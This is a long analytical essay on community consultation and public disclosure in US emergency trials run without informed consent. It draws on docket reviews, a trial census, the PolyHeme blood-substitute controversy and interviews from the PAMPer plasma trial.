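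Planning began in 2020 with two Community Engagement Studios, one for patients and community members and one for clinicians. In a studio, a paid panel of 8 to 12 people with experience of a condition advises researchers for two hours. Patients and families recommended social media over television and radio, and suggested working with local clinics and support networks. The team then wrote a template of required and optional activities. Each hospital had to complete at least four kinds of consultation and four kinds of disclosure. The review board at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which coordinated the trial, approved the plans, and boards at the other hospitals advised on local circumstances, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for a Multicenter Randomized Trial*.

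Vanderbilt carried out its own consultation and disclosure over 12 months from February 2021, and the other five hospitals took nine months from September 2023. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, between 51 and 348 at each hospital. About a quarter of the respondents were Black and 19% were Hispanic. About 96% agreed that the trial was important, and 92% agreed with enrolling patients without consent or were indifferent to it. Because the 92% combines agreement with indifference, it shows that few people objected but not how many approved.

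The team also invited more than 200 local groups, including churches, first responders and support groups for people with lung disease or stroke, to studios or town halls. In total, 82 people attended nine studios and 156 attended nine town halls. At one town hall, a survivor of emergency intubation who sat on the trial's steering committee helped explain what critical illness is like.

People at these sessions generally supported the trial, and some were surprised that nobody had done it before. They mostly asked for honesty. They wanted doctors to tell patients promptly that they had been in a trial, and researchers to share the results. At a studio for Black participants, people said that researchers needed to work deliberately to earn trust because of past abuses. Another participant wanted to know how the drugs affected African Americans in particular. A survey with fixed answers could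 easily have missed these responses.

In response to the feedback, the team revised documents for patients and changed how it explained the trial to them and their families and how it trained coordinators to approach them. These changes matter to someone who wakes up to learn that they were in an experiment, but they concern communication rather than which patients the trial enrolled or what it did to them. Lewis and colleagues say they acted on many recommendations but did not track the number or type of changes, so they cannot say how many came from the community and how many from colleagues or review boards. The FDA recommends that public disclosure include the concerns people raised and any changes that followed, which researchers can do only from memory if they have not kept a running record.

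For disclosure, all six hospitals bought advertisements on Facebook or Instagram to tell people that the trial would enrol patients without consent and to link to its website. Together, the advertisements received about 1.2 million views for $8,291, or less than a cent per view. The five hospitals that reported clicks had only about 10,500 from some 758,000 views, and 8,000 of those clicks came from one hospital. The website had 16,635 visitors in the busiest six months. Every hospital also issued a press release, but these led to only two newspaper articles and one local television segment.

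Consultation and disclosure took an average of 139 staff hours and cost about $18,822 per hospital. The total was $112,931, or roughly $48 per trial patient. Consultation accounted for $83,080, about $80 for each of the thousand or so people who answered a survey in person or came to a session. Nearly all of the consultation money paid for doctors' and coordinators' time, so spending less on advertising would do little to lower the cost of consultation.

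Earlier trials had reported total costs of $50,000 to $60,000 per site and up to three years of work. Lewis and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to social media, since their personnel costs were similar to those of earlier trials. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the new trial's total leaves out the coordinating center's substantial work on templates and support, as well as the time of hospital press offices. Staff also estimated their hours afterwards, and some hospitals already had people experienced in community work. A hospital without such experience or support should expect to pay more.

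### Bracelets and votes

The trial's website and advertisements also told people how to request an opt-out bracelet from the trial staff. A doctor who saw the bracelet in an emergency would not enrol the person wearing it. Some other trials offer a wallet card instead. The rule does not require an opt-out mechanism, and the FDA leaves the decision to review boards. But the FDA encourages researchers to help people avoid research they would object to, and advises them to train emergency staff to look for the bracelet or card.

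Unlike a public meeting, the bracelet gives an individual the power to refuse. But it puts all the work on the person who objects. They have to hear about the trial, ask for a bracelet and keep it on for more than three years in case they become critically ill near one of six hospitals. With ordinary consent, a patient who does nothing stays out of the study. This difference is serious because few people hear about most trials in advance.

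The trial also gave patients a say after enrolment began, which the rule does not require either. Six patients were full voting members of the steering committee, one from a group for survivors of severe lung failure and one from each of the five regions. They took part in all major decisions. A council of patients, community members and clinicians advised the team twice a year, and the team held additional studios three times a year on topics such as how to tell patients they had been enrolled. The research funder had recommended this kind of involvement, and Lewis and colleagues warn that other trials may not have the money for it.

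A vote gives more influence than a comment at a town hall because the rest of the committee has to count it. How much six votes can achieve depends on the committee's size and whether its members are divided. The patients who cast them also joined the project as investigators, so they were helping to run a trial they had already agreed to support.

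## Who checked the consultations, and what did they find?

Researchers usually organize and report on the consultation for their own trial. The local review board, which may belong to the same hospital, is the first to check their work. It approves the consultation plan and considers the responses before it votes on the trial. According to FDA guidance, the board must keep its records for at least three years after the trial, and the FDA may inspect and copy them.

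The FDA must also authorize the trial in writing before the sponsor can start it. It can halt a drug trial, or one hospital's part in it, if the sponsor has not met the conditions of the emergency exception. This power is strong against a sponsor that skips consultation but harder to use against one that consults poorly, because the FDA has set no standard for a good consultation. The agency encourages researchers and boards to evaluate how well their consultations worked, but does not require it. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, which reviews earlier studies of what patients and the public think, also notes that researchers need not show that their consultation succeeded.

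Outsiders have to rely on the FDA's public docket, 95S-0158. eCFR's *Emergency research under § 50.24 of this chapter* (1996) determines what goes into it. The board gives the sponsor copies of whatever the researchers disclosed to the public, and the sponsor must promptly send these to the docket. The copies may include newspaper advertisements, recordings of radio programmes and minutes of community meetings. After the trial, the sponsor must also file what it told the public about the results.

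The regulation on docket filings does not mention consultation, so a sponsor has to prove that it announced the trial, but not what anyone said in reply. Most sponsors file some evidence of consultation anyway, in whatever form they like. A board's refusal does not have to go into the docket either, although the sponsor must report it to the FDA and other boards. An outsider who reads the docket can therefore learn about trials that went ahead, but cannot count the ones that boards stopped.

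### What the docket contained

In 2018, Haggins and colleagues published a review of the consultation and disclosure activities recorded in the docket. They used only the 6,998 pages available online and found 34 trials. For *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (2019), Feldman, Hey and colleagues requested the whole docket in person and received 15,958 pages, including 289 documents that the FDA had not yet sorted. They found 41 trials from the first two decades of the rule, 27 of which had filed survey results from a total of 42,448 people.

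The other 14 trials may have consulted people too, by survey or by other methods. One of them had published the results of 2,079 surveys but not filed them. One of the 27 filed only six responses. Three trials, two of seizure drugs and one of a hormone for brain injury, accounted for just over half of the people surveyed, so the combined results may not describe a typical trial. A large number of responses does not prove that the public accepted a trial. The docket holds 2,993 responses for PolyHeme, a blood substitute whose trial later caused a public dispute.

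Feldman and colleagues sorted the survey questions into four kinds. The table shows the share of people who approved, first in random telephone surveys, then in convenience samples (people the researchers could easily reach, such as those at a fair or a meeting), and overall. The last column shows how many said no. The rest were neutral or did not answer.

| What people were asked to approve | Random surveys | Convenience samples | Everyone | Said no |
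|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the trial in their community | 80.6% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| Their own enrolment | 70.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 15.7% |
| A family member's enrolment | 73.3% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Research without consent in principle | 68.2% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 24.8% |

Approval was 28 percentage points higher for holding the trial in the community than for the principle behind it. Feldman and colleagues point out that reluctance to deny others a possible new treatment, which some researchers have suggested as the reason, cannot explain the gap, because someone who rejects the principle is also deciding for others. A simpler explanation is that the community question concerns one trial, which the interviewer has just described, while the principle also covers trials that nobody has described. If so, a board may reasonably give the 86.5% some weight when it considers a particular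 trial, but nobody should cite that figure as public support for the rule.

The gap may also arise because the rows of the table cover different sets of trials and people. Only 6,428 people answered the family question, compared with 34,671 who answered the one about their own enrolment.

Wording varied even within a single row. Some surveys asked whether people would "want" to be in the study, and others whether they would "be okay with being included", though people can be okay with something they do not want. Hospitals in the same trial sometimes worded the question differently, so a board comparing its city's answers with another's could mistake a difference in wording for a difference in opinion. Feldman and colleagues recommend a standard, validated questionnaire for all trials.

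The sampling method also affects the results, in ways that are hard to predict. Convenience samples were more favourable than random surveys to a trial in the community, but less favourable to the principle. About two thirds of the answers on the principle came from convenience samples. If each method had supplied half, overall approval would have been 61% instead of 58.4%. Convenience samples also differ from one another, since some people answered after a long explanation at a small meeting and others after a brief one at a large fair.

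### Who answered, and who ended up in the trials

Feldman and colleagues checked whether the surveys had reached the people most at risk by comparing the respondents with the trial patients. The patient data came from Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim (2018), *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration’s ‘Exception From Informed Consent’ Pathway*, which covered the same 41 trials. Among people whose race the researchers had recorded, Black Americans made up 16.7% of US respondents but 29.3% of US patients. Men made up 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of patients.

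Race was missing for more than a quarter of the US patients, but even if none of them were Black, the Black share would still have been 21.2%. The survey figures are less certain because the three trials that supplied half the respondents reported race and sex as percentages, which may describe everyone who took part in the consultation and not just those who completed a survey.

Many investigators said they made a point of contacting Black community groups, yet Black people made up only 17.5% of the convenience samples, compared with 13.7% of the random ones. Perhaps fewer Black residents answered the telephone, or investigators called the wrong districts. Gunshot wounds, cardiac arrest and other emergencies may also affect some residents more than others, in which case even a perfectly representative sample of the city would not resemble the patients.

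Investigators can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. Some weighted by sex, but they matched the general population, which is about half men, when nearly two thirds of the patients were men. Nobody weighted by race. Feldman and colleagues think that weighting to match the people likely to be enrolled would better suit the purpose of consultation.

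The imbalance matters because the docket suggests that people's views differ. Most sponsors had filed only totals, not separate results by race or sex, so Feldman and colleagues tested whether approval was lower in groups with a larger share of Black people or men, after allowing for the sampling method. Each increase of ten percentage points in a group's share of Black respondents was associated with 29.7% lower odds of approving the principle (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 43.0%). For example, if 60% of a group approve, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Lowering those odds by 29.7% gives about 1.05, or 51% approval.

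For the same difference, the odds of accepting a trial in the community fell by 13.0% and the odds of accepting a relative's enrolment fell by 18.0%. The odds of people accepting their own enrolment fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance. Groups with more men were also less willing to accept any of the three, though they were no less favourable to the principle.

These results are for groups, so they do not prove that Black individuals approved less often than their white neighbours. Groups with more Black respondents may, for example, come from cities where residents of every race trust the local hospital less. The result on the principle also comes from only 16 groups. Only individual answers could show whether approval differed by race within a community, and Feldman and colleagues want the FDA to require sponsors to file them.

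### How an average can hide an objection

Weighting would make the average more representative, but it would not tell a board much about a minority's views. Suppose that 60% of Black respondents and 80% of all others approve of a trial. These rates are invented, but the population shares are the ones Feldman and colleagues found. If 16.7% of respondents are Black, total approval is

0.167 × 60% + 0.833 × 80% = 76.7%.

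If the board weights the answers so that Black respondents count for 29.3%, like the patients, total approval becomes

0.293 × 60% + 0.707 × 80% = 74.1%.

The correction lowers the total by about two and a half points, which is unlikely to change any board's vote. But with or without it, 40% of Black respondents do not approve, twice the share among everyone else. Even if 60% of Black respondents did not approve, the weighted total would still show 68% approval. A board that saw only this figure might think the trial had comfortable support.

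Boards therefore need to see each group's results separately, with enough people in each group for the percentages to be reliable. They would still have to decide what to do about a group that objects, but they would know that it objects. For most of the surveys Feldman and colleagues read, a board could not have used the totals filed in the docket to find out whether any group objected.

### Trials that outsiders could not find

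*A 20‐year Review* (Klein, Moore and colleagues, 2018) examined 28 studies published in medical journals, of which 24 had used the emergency exception and four the matching HHS waiver. Only 13 of the 28 mentioned community consultation, and ten mentioned public disclosure. Only 13 gave any of the eight criteria that justify enrolling patients without consent. Journal articles are short, so an omission does not prove that the researchers skipped a step, but readers of most of these articles could not tell from them whether anyone had consulted the public.

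It is also hard to find out which trials took place. Snyder and Merz (2022), in *A Census of Clinical Trials Conducted Under the US Exception from Informed Consent Rule*, tried to list them all. They found 52 trials in earlier reviews, then searched the internet and emailed 99 authors and investigators. About a third did not reply, and one person they approached was "outright hostile". By April 2022 they had found 105 trials, of which 77 were complete, ten were recruiting patients and the rest had not started or never would. The final version of the census lists 110, according to *Use Caution When Leveraging Exception from Informed Consent Rule* (2023). Merz considers the difficulty of identifying the trials to be the most notable finding of the census.

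At least 63 of the trials had finished by the end of 2016. Feldman and colleagues read the docket as it stood in October 2017 and found only 37 completed trials, so at least 26 were missing. Snyder and Merz could not explain why. Some trials may have come under the HHS waiver alone, so their sponsors had no duty to file with the FDA. Other sponsors may have failed to file. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the FDA keeps trials' application numbers confidential. This is a serious failing in a rule that depends on public disclosure. The 27 trials with surveys in the docket are also a smaller share of the total than they seemed, and nobody knows whether consultations in the missing trials went better or worse.

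### Why so many trials stopped early

Snyder and Merz also recorded how the trials ended. Excluding nine small pilot studies, 68 had been completed, and 30 of these (44%) had stopped before enrolling all their planned patients. In 17 of the 30, the reasons included safety or futility (results so far that made the trial very unlikely to show a benefit). Nine had trouble recruiting. Only one stopped because the new treatment was clearly better.

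Trials outside the emergency exception stop early less often, and usually for different reasons. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* counts 905 early terminations among 7,646 registered trials, or 12%, and at least two thirds of these were unrelated to the trial's own data. In *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States*, 22.7% of cancer trials stopped early, but only 12% of those stopped because the treatment was not working or was toxic. That share was 13% among the 367 stopped trials at German and Californian university hospitals in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared with 57% among stopped trials under the emergency exception.

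One explanation is that emergency treatments are hard to improve. The 2018 review by Feldman and colleagues supports this. Of 24 trials designed to show that a new treatment was better, only two succeeded, and many of the treatments had adverse effects, including more deaths in some cases. Snyder and Merz suggest that researchers, boards and the FDA could use such results to judge future trials more realistically. In consultations, people who hear that a trial offers a prospect of benefit might answer differently if they also heard that most earlier trials of this kind had found none.

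Some of the difference in stopping rates may reflect better supervision rather than worse treatments. A trial can stop for futility only if somebody looks at the results before the end. Every trial under the emergency exception must have an independent data monitoring committee, but many ordinary trials do not have one. Trials in acute stroke, another emergency, lend some support to both explanations. Snyder and Merz cite a review in which 41% of 96 stroke trials stopped early, almost as high a share as under the emergency exception, but only about 9% of the 96 stopped for futility or safety, compared with 25% under the exception.

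The early stops are the clearest sign in these reviews that a safeguard changed what happened to patients. In 17 trials, they spared people a useless or dangerous treatment. The census does not record whether a monitoring committee recommended each stop, but such committees exist to spot these problems. No similar count exists for consultation, because researchers do not have to record what they changed in response to the public. Feldman and colleagues want the FDA to require this. Five trials in the census ended for various reasons after community engagement but before enrolling a patient. Public opposition may have been one of the reasons, but the census does not list them for each trial.

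Monitoring still cannot replace consultation. A monitoring committee can act only on results, so some patients must face the risk first, and the full trials in the census enrolled an average of 1,241 people each. Consultation can also reveal that people object to a trial even if the treatment works, which outcome data cannot show, and it can uncover misunderstandings. When Catherine Ross, a paediatrician in Boston, and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 60 families of children in intensive care about a planned trial of epinephrine for dangerously low blood pressure, some parents wrongly believed that their child's medical history ruled the child out of the trial. Others wanted more time to decide, so the researchers changed their disclosure plan to let staff approach families again.

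## Were the consultations token?

Participation is token when it appears to give people influence but has no realistic chance of changing the decision. Much of the evidence for the charge that consultations under the emergency exception were token comes from the trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute that paramedics gave to badly injured people in the mid-2000s.

Northfield Laboratories, a small company in Evanston, Illinois, made PolyHeme by extracting the oxygen-carrying protein hemoglobin from human red blood cells and linking the molecules together. PolyHeme is compatible with every blood type and can be stored for more than a year, so ambulances can carry it. Because ambulances generally do not carry blood, paramedics without a substitute can give a bleeding patient only saline (salt water), which restores fluid volume but carries no oxygen.

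When paramedics reached a patient in hemorrhagic shock (circulatory failure from heavy bleeding), they gave either saline or PolyHeme, chosen at random. At the hospital, patients in the saline group received blood if they needed it. The PolyHeme group kept receiving PolyHeme instead of blood, up to six units over as long as 12 hours. Staff were supposed to seek consent at that point from the patient or a representative, but the patient stayed in the trial unless someone formally withdrew them.

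By March 2006, review boards in 18 states had approved the trial. Northfield's consultation was large by the standards of the time, and the FDA docket holds nearly 3,000 survey responses about it. At Duke University in North Carolina, staff held eight information sessions and set up kiosks in busy places. An official there cited a poll in which 90% of the local community said the medical need outweighed the ethical implications, according to the Duke Chronicle's *PolyHeme trials resume in Durham* (2006).

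### The hospital phase

In an open letter to review boards, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that half of the trial did not qualify for the emergency exception. Grassley (2006), the senator who chaired the Finance Committee, forwarded the letter to the FDA. The bioethicists supported trials without consent in principle, and they wanted to remove what they saw as a defect in this one rather than stop it.

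The rule allows research without consent only where existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. That condition holds in an ambulance, because saline cannot correct hemorrhagic shock and patients often die before they reach a hospital. It no longer holds once they arrive, because blood is available there and works. Kipnis, King and Nelson therefore thought the waiver should end as soon as staff had suitable blood, and that patients should then receive PolyHeme only if they or their representatives agreed.

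Northfield replied that blood has its own dangers. Research had linked early transfusion to multiple organ failure, and some data suggested that PolyHeme might avoid the problem. The company conceded that blood was available in the hospital but said "it may not be the optimal treatment", according to The Pharma Letter's *Northfield rejects Sen Grassley's concerns over its PolyHeme trial* (2006).

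The bioethicists had already accepted that nobody knew whether blood or PolyHeme gave patients the better chance, and said that this uncertainty justified a trial with consent. Their objection was to the word "unsatisfactory". Saline is unsatisfactory because it does not treat the condition, while blood is unsatisfactory only because it carries risks, as every treatment does. If carrying risks is enough, the exception covers almost any emergency in which a company has a promising alternative. Northfield does not explain in its reply where the limit would then be, so the bioethicists have the stronger argument.

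Kipnis, King and Nelson also wondered why the hospital phase lasted 12 hours, when trauma centers typically receive patients within an hour of injury. In this trial the median journey took 26 minutes. A 12-hour wait for blood resembles the situation of a wounded soldier who can't be evacuated, and the US Army had funded early work on the product. If the phase was designed with soldiers in mind, civilians in American cities were bearing extra risk for other people's benefit. They offered this as a suspicion, and their argument did not depend on it.

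A trial could have given a blood substitute without consent only on the way to the hospital. Biopure, a rival company, proposed this for its own product, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Substitute blood development suffers blow*. The FDA blocked that trial three times on safety grounds, so it was willing to stop research of this kind when it found the data unsatisfactory.

### What residents heard about it

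The Office for Human Research Protections, which advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, had been worried about PolyHeme since June 2004. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006) lists the office's three objections. The office agreed with the bioethicists about the hospital phase. It also found that the consultation had emphasized the ambulance phase and played down the hospital phase, and that both the consultation and the public disclosure had underestimated the risks and overestimated the benefits.

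The second objection is the most damaging to the consultation. Hardly anyone opposed letting paramedics try something better than saline. If residents heard mainly about the ambulance part of the trial, then even high approval across nearly 3,000 answers is little evidence of what they thought about the part that needed discussion.

In *Bad blood?*, the San Diego Reader's investigation of the trial's local site, King gave examples of how the materials misled people. At most sites, King said, the investigator showed slides and gave out handouts that Northfield had prepared. The handouts listed the number of "patients" already "treated" with PolyHeme, although everyone who had received it was a research subject and nobody had yet shown that it was a treatment. David Hoyt, the lead investigator in San Diego, told a television station that the product "does not seem to have any risk at all",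 according to *The Polyheme® Trial Pt. 3*, a page by CIRCARE, a campaign group that opposed the trial.

There were reasons for concern at the time. In 1998 Baxter, another manufacturer, had abandoned its own blood substitute after more than 20 patients who received it died. Northfield had then tested PolyHeme in consenting heart patients, and 10 of 80 had heart attacks. Fierce Healthcare's *Northfield says blood substitute trial was above board* reports a newspaper's claim that the company "quietly shut down" that trial, and the company's insistence that it had done nothing wrong. Northfield's researchers had attributed the heart attacks to doctors' inexperience with the product. That explanation may have been correct, but residents could hardly judge it without hearing about the heart attacks.

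Review boards were not much better informed. In 2008 Natanson, Kern, Lurie and colleagues pooled the results of trials of several blood substitutes and found a higher risk of heart attack and death. *FDA said to have ignored blood substitute dangers* reports their argument that the FDA could have prevented later deaths by pausing such trials, and that scientists, the public and review boards had lacked the data to see the danger. Even an honest local investigator could not have shared figures that companies and the FDA kept confidential.

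San Diego's residents knew even less. In January 2004, Northfield's chief executive reminded Hoyt that details of the trial at the site were only for the study team. When the newspaper asked for the research plan, the university blacked out large parts of it, including the minimum efforts staff would make to reach a patient's family. The city chose ambulance crews in three of its poorest areas because those areas had the most severe injuries. Hoyt defended the choice on the same ground and said that the trial had very broad support, but that telling the residents of those particular neighbourhoods "wasn't something we specifically considered".

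The FDA did respond to the human-research office, but slowly. In March 2005 it wrote that its staff had asked Northfield for more documents and had discussed making the consultation materials describe the study more clearly at sites where the trial had not yet begun. This was a real correction, but it did not help people at sites already enrolling patients, and it left the hospital phase unchanged. The office also asked for a joint review of how the exception was working. Seven months later the FDA answered that it would finish an internal review first. By May 2006 Northfield had enrolled more than 90% of its patients.

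### Boards that refused

Some review boards saw the problem without help from the public. The board at Froedtert Memorial Lutheran Hospital in Milwaukee refused the trial because blood is a satisfactory treatment once a patient is in the hospital. Boston Medical Center turned it down for similar reasons. Leonard Glantz, a lawyer who served on the Boston board, said in Proto (2006), a medical magazine, that it was unethical to replace a known lifesaving treatment with an unproven one without consent.

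Kipnis, King and Nelson could not confirm that Northfield had reported these refusals to the FDA and the other boards. They failed to get a list of the boards involved, and posted a query on an internet forum for board members. All four people who replied agreed with them, but none came from a board that had approved the trial. They used the open letter as a substitute for the reporting that the rule already required.

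The news did reach San Diego, at least. Northfield wrote to Hoyt in August 2004 about the Milwaukee decision and gave the reason for it, but the city's ambulances still joined the trial in November. King suspected that many boards were overworked, did not know the rule well, and assumed that anything the FDA had allowed must comply with it. If so, forwarding a refusal to the next board achieves little unless that board has to answer the argument for it in writing.

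In November 2005, the independent committee monitoring the results advised Northfield, for the fourth time, to continue the trial without changes, according to BioCentury's *PolyHeme* (2005). This advice could not settle the matter either, because the committee's job was to compare outcomes and the dispute was about whether anyone should have been in the hospital phase without agreeing to it.

### How the trial ended

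Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients* reports that 714 patients took part, 350 of them in the PolyHeme group. The first reports gave 46 deaths with PolyHeme and 35 with standard care, a difference that Northfield called not statistically significant, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Preliminary Data on Blood Substitute Grim*. In the final publication, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the control group had died within 30 days, or about 47 and 35 people.

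Duke Health explained the lack of statistical significance as "meaning the outcomes were similar", which goes too far. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one percentage point fewer deaths with PolyHeme to about eight and a half points more. The trial did not prove that PolyHeme killed anyone, but it could not rule out a serious increase in deaths. The hoped-for advantage over blood did not appear either, as multiple organ failure occurred in 7.4% of the PolyHeme group and 5.5% of the control group. The investigators still considered the balance of benefit and risk favourable where blood is needed but unavailable, which was the situation in the ambulance, where nobody had objected to the trial.

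The critics' objection would have been just as strong if PolyHeme had saved lives, so these results do not prove them right. The FDA never approved the product. In October 2006, when the emergency exception rule was ten years old, the agency held a public hearing on its draft guidance for the rule, and consultation drew more discussion than any other subject. Two organizations of emergency researchers acknowledged that few people attend public meetings and that those who do are probably unrepresentative. According to FDAnews' *Public Comments Suggest Changes to Rule on Emergency Exceptions to Informed Consent*, the American College of Emergency Physicians listed the purpose of consultation among several unresolved issues.

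### Does anyone hear about the trial?

PolyHeme was an unusual trial, and one bad case does not show that every consultation is token. But some of the complaints about it also apply to trials that follow the rule carefully, starting with how few people ever learn that a trial exists.

Glenn McGee, a bioethicist in Albany, New York, surveyed people around one PolyHeme hospital and compared the answers with surveys elsewhere. Agres's *Controversial blood trial continues* reported that awareness of the trial was twice as high in Albany as in any other surveyed region, and that McGee found "a shockingly small number" of people in those other regions who knew of it. An older survey of emergency patients and visitors, one of 12 studies covered by *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, found that 5% of 530 people knew of research in their community under the exception.

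*Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews about PAMPer, a trial that tested whether giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, during helicopter transport would save patients at risk of bleeding to death. Before the trial, researchers had publicized it through radio, newspapers, websites, YouTube videos, flyers and random telephone calls to the areas concerned. In 2019 Campwala completed 93 telephone interviews with patients enrolled at the Pittsburgh site and their relatives. None of those interviewed had learned of the trial through these efforts or known that it was possible to opt out.

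Forgetting may explain part of this result. The publicity was in 2012 and 2013, and the typical interview came three and a half years after the injury. Nearly half of the respondents did not remember that they or their relative had been in the trial, so some could easily have forgotten a radio item. Still, if 5% had known and remembered, one would expect four or five of the 93 to mention it. Awareness was probably very low, even if it was not zero.

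Defenders can reply that publicity only has to reach journalists, patient groups and determined opponents. The PolyHeme trial partly supports this, since a local newspaper and a few academics exposed its faults. The reply is weaker for the opt-out. At PolyHeme meetings, researchers offered bracelets that read "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". A few hundred people around Duke and about 50 in the Richmond area got one, according to VCU News (2006).

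In the PAMPer interviews, 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known how. In a town of 10,000 people, that rate would mean 860 bracelets. Many of those people would never get round to asking for one or would soon stop wearing it, and PAMPer was a different trial. But the gap between 860 and the actual number is so large that the number of bracelets cannot measure how many people object.

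### Approval after the event

Of the 93 respondents in PAMPer, 90.3% were glad that they or their relative had taken part, 88.2% agreed with their own enrolment without consent, and 81.7% agreed with the use of the exception for the trial as a whole. A defender of the consultations may argue that the poor publicity did little harm if patients approve once they find out.

The figures probably overstate how favorably people viewed the trial, because those who were angry about it or had lost someone in it were less likely to respond. Only about a quarter of the living patients whom Campwala had a way to contact took part, as did 43.5% of the relatives. Another 32 people refused the interview, and seven found the patient's death too painful to discuss. Only one respondent was Black. Just nine interviews were with relatives of patients who had died, although about a quarter of the Pittsburgh patients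 were dead by then.

Campwala and colleagues also tested whether the trial's result affected people's views. Plasma had lowered the death rate by 9.8 percentage points, and after hearing this, 94.6% of respondents agreed with their own enrolment without consent. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that plasma had made no difference or done harm, agreement fell to 79.6%. Agreement with the exception for the trial as a whole rose from 81.7% to 84.9% after respondents heard the true result, then fell to 72.0% when they imagined the bad one. They already knew the true result when they imagined the bad one, so a real failure might have lowered approval further.

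This makes later approval a poor justification for enrolment. Doctors must decide whether to enrol a patient before they know whether the treatment works, so they cannot rely on a reason that depends on the result. If later approval were enough, an enrolment that was right at the time could become wrong months afterwards, when the data came in. Patients killed by a harmful treatment also could not approve or object.

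It is also unclear what people approved of. Only 43.0% accepted using chance to decide who received plasma, even when they knew that the trial had succeeded. Random assignment made PAMPer an experiment, and many respondents may have been glad of the helicopter, the doctors and the plasma without accepting that chance should determine their treatment. Earlier surveys found a similar pattern. In one, 83% of emergency patients would accept an experimental drug without consent outside a study, but only 70% would accept it in a randomized trial.

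Later approval is still useful as evidence about the next trial. The PAMPer interviews suggest that most patients in a similar trial would not refuse if someone could ask them. In an older study of deferred consent, which enrolled 531 patients first and asked later, only six patients' families reacted negatively. Predicting that most people would agree can help a board decide whether a trial is reasonable, but the minority still loses the chance to say no. If 8.6% of all 501 PAMPer patients would have opted out, that minority was about 43 people.

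### Is the decision already made?

Critics also complain that researchers consult the public only after they have fixed the design. In San Diego, the university held its public meeting about PolyHeme on 6 August 2003, but a letter written the following year by the head of its research-protection programme refers to the board's "decision to support this protocol in July 2003". The notice of the meeting described a study "to be conducted in our community", which CIRCARE's *The Polyheme® Trial Pt. 2* calls a fait accompli. People who came to the meeting would have had little reason to think that the question was still open. The July decision may have been provisional, however, as it would be at a university that gives approval in principle first, and the ambulances did not start the study until 2004.

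There are good reasons to consult late: residents need a definite plan to react to, and all the hospitals in a trial have to follow the same protocol. Late consultation works if a community can reject the whole plan, or if some parts remain open. In the PolyHeme trial, residents who welcomed the ambulance phase but wanted blood in the hospital could not have had both. Northfield had agreed the design with the FDA in June 2003, so a local board that wanted that combination would have had to reject the trial or ask Northfield to reopen a national protocol. Sponsors could avoid this problem by consulting a few people during planning, as the ketamine and etomidate trial did, and the rest afterwards.

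### Who writes the questions?

The organization that wants the trial usually also prepares the explanation and the survey, because it knows the product best and common materials ensure that people in Denver and Detroit hear the same thing. But common materials also spread an error to every site at once, as the PolyHeme handouts did. Sending them to the FDA first does not guarantee accuracy. The agency was still discussing clearer wording with Northfield after paramedics in several cities had begun enrolling patients.

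Investigators also choose how to word the questions and report the answers. The 90% figure from Durham came from a question about whether medical need outweighed ethical implications, which encourages people to treat ethics as an obstacle to medicine. Some investigators also count neutral answers together with favourable ones, as in the sedative trial's 92% figure. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial of the PulsePoint mobile application*, which concerns a telephone app that alerts bystanders to a nearby cardiac arrest, reports that 95% of 187 online respondents ranged from "very comfortable" to "neutral". A board should see the neutral answers separately.

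Someone other than the sponsor could write the questions, or at least check them. A board could require the survey to ask separately about the most disputed feature of the trial. For PolyHeme, one sentence would have been enough to ask whether doctors may withhold available blood for up to 12 hours from a patient who has not agreed. Nobody can know how people would have answered, but their answers would at least have been about the trial that Northfield was running.

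### Can opposition stop a trial?

Neither the rule nor the FDA's guidance sets a level of opposition at which a trial must stop. This looks like the clearest sign of token participation, since organizers can ignore the answers they get and proceed. The lack of a limit may matter in practice, because in most questionnaire surveys in the review of 12 studies, about half of the people did not agree with research without consent in general, though more would take part themselves.

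A fixed threshold would have its own faults. If the threshold were 60% support, a sponsor could meet it by surveying a sympathetic sample or asking a vague question, and a community with 59% support for a very promising treatment would lose access to it. A threshold would also let a majority accept risks on behalf of people who object. Leaving the decision to a board's judgment avoids these problems, provided the board sometimes refuses.

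Several PolyHeme sites did drop out, for different reasons. The Senate Finance Committee reported that researchers in Oregon suspended their participation because they could not obtain local approval after sparsely attended community meetings. By December 2005 they had dropped the plan, according to a headline in *The Oregonian*. This is the best example of the consultation requirement stopping a trial, though public opposition was not the cause. The meetings did not produce a response that could convince anyone the public had been consulted, and approval was withheld for that reason. Elsewhere, empty meetings did not prevent approval.

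BioCentury's *PolyHeme update* (2006) reported that Inova Fairfax Hospital in Virginia suspended enrolment in April 2006 because of unfavourable media reports and community concerns. The public influenced this decision, but only after the hospital had completed its consultation and joined the trial. People reacted to newspaper accounts and a Senate inquiry, which provided information the consultation had left out. Albany Medical Center, where awareness was highest, also suspended enrolment. Its investigator did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason is unknown.

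After Duke's board had approved the trial, a citizen pointed out to regulators that North Carolina's Patient's Bill of Rights required informed consent from every participant. Duke put the trial on hold in January 2005 and, with two other universities, asked the state to amend the rule, according to INDY Week's *Duke blood test put on hold*. The trial eventually went ahead and enrolled seven patients. One person citing an enforceable right had delayed it by about a year, which eight information sessions had not done. The universities also had to argue for the change before a public body that could refuse.

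The Milwaukee and Boston refusals came from boards that read the rule strictly. These cases suggest that consultation has the most effect when someone with the power to refuse is willing to act on the results. Public comments alone changed very little in the PolyHeme trial, and the hospital phase remained in the protocol until the last patient.

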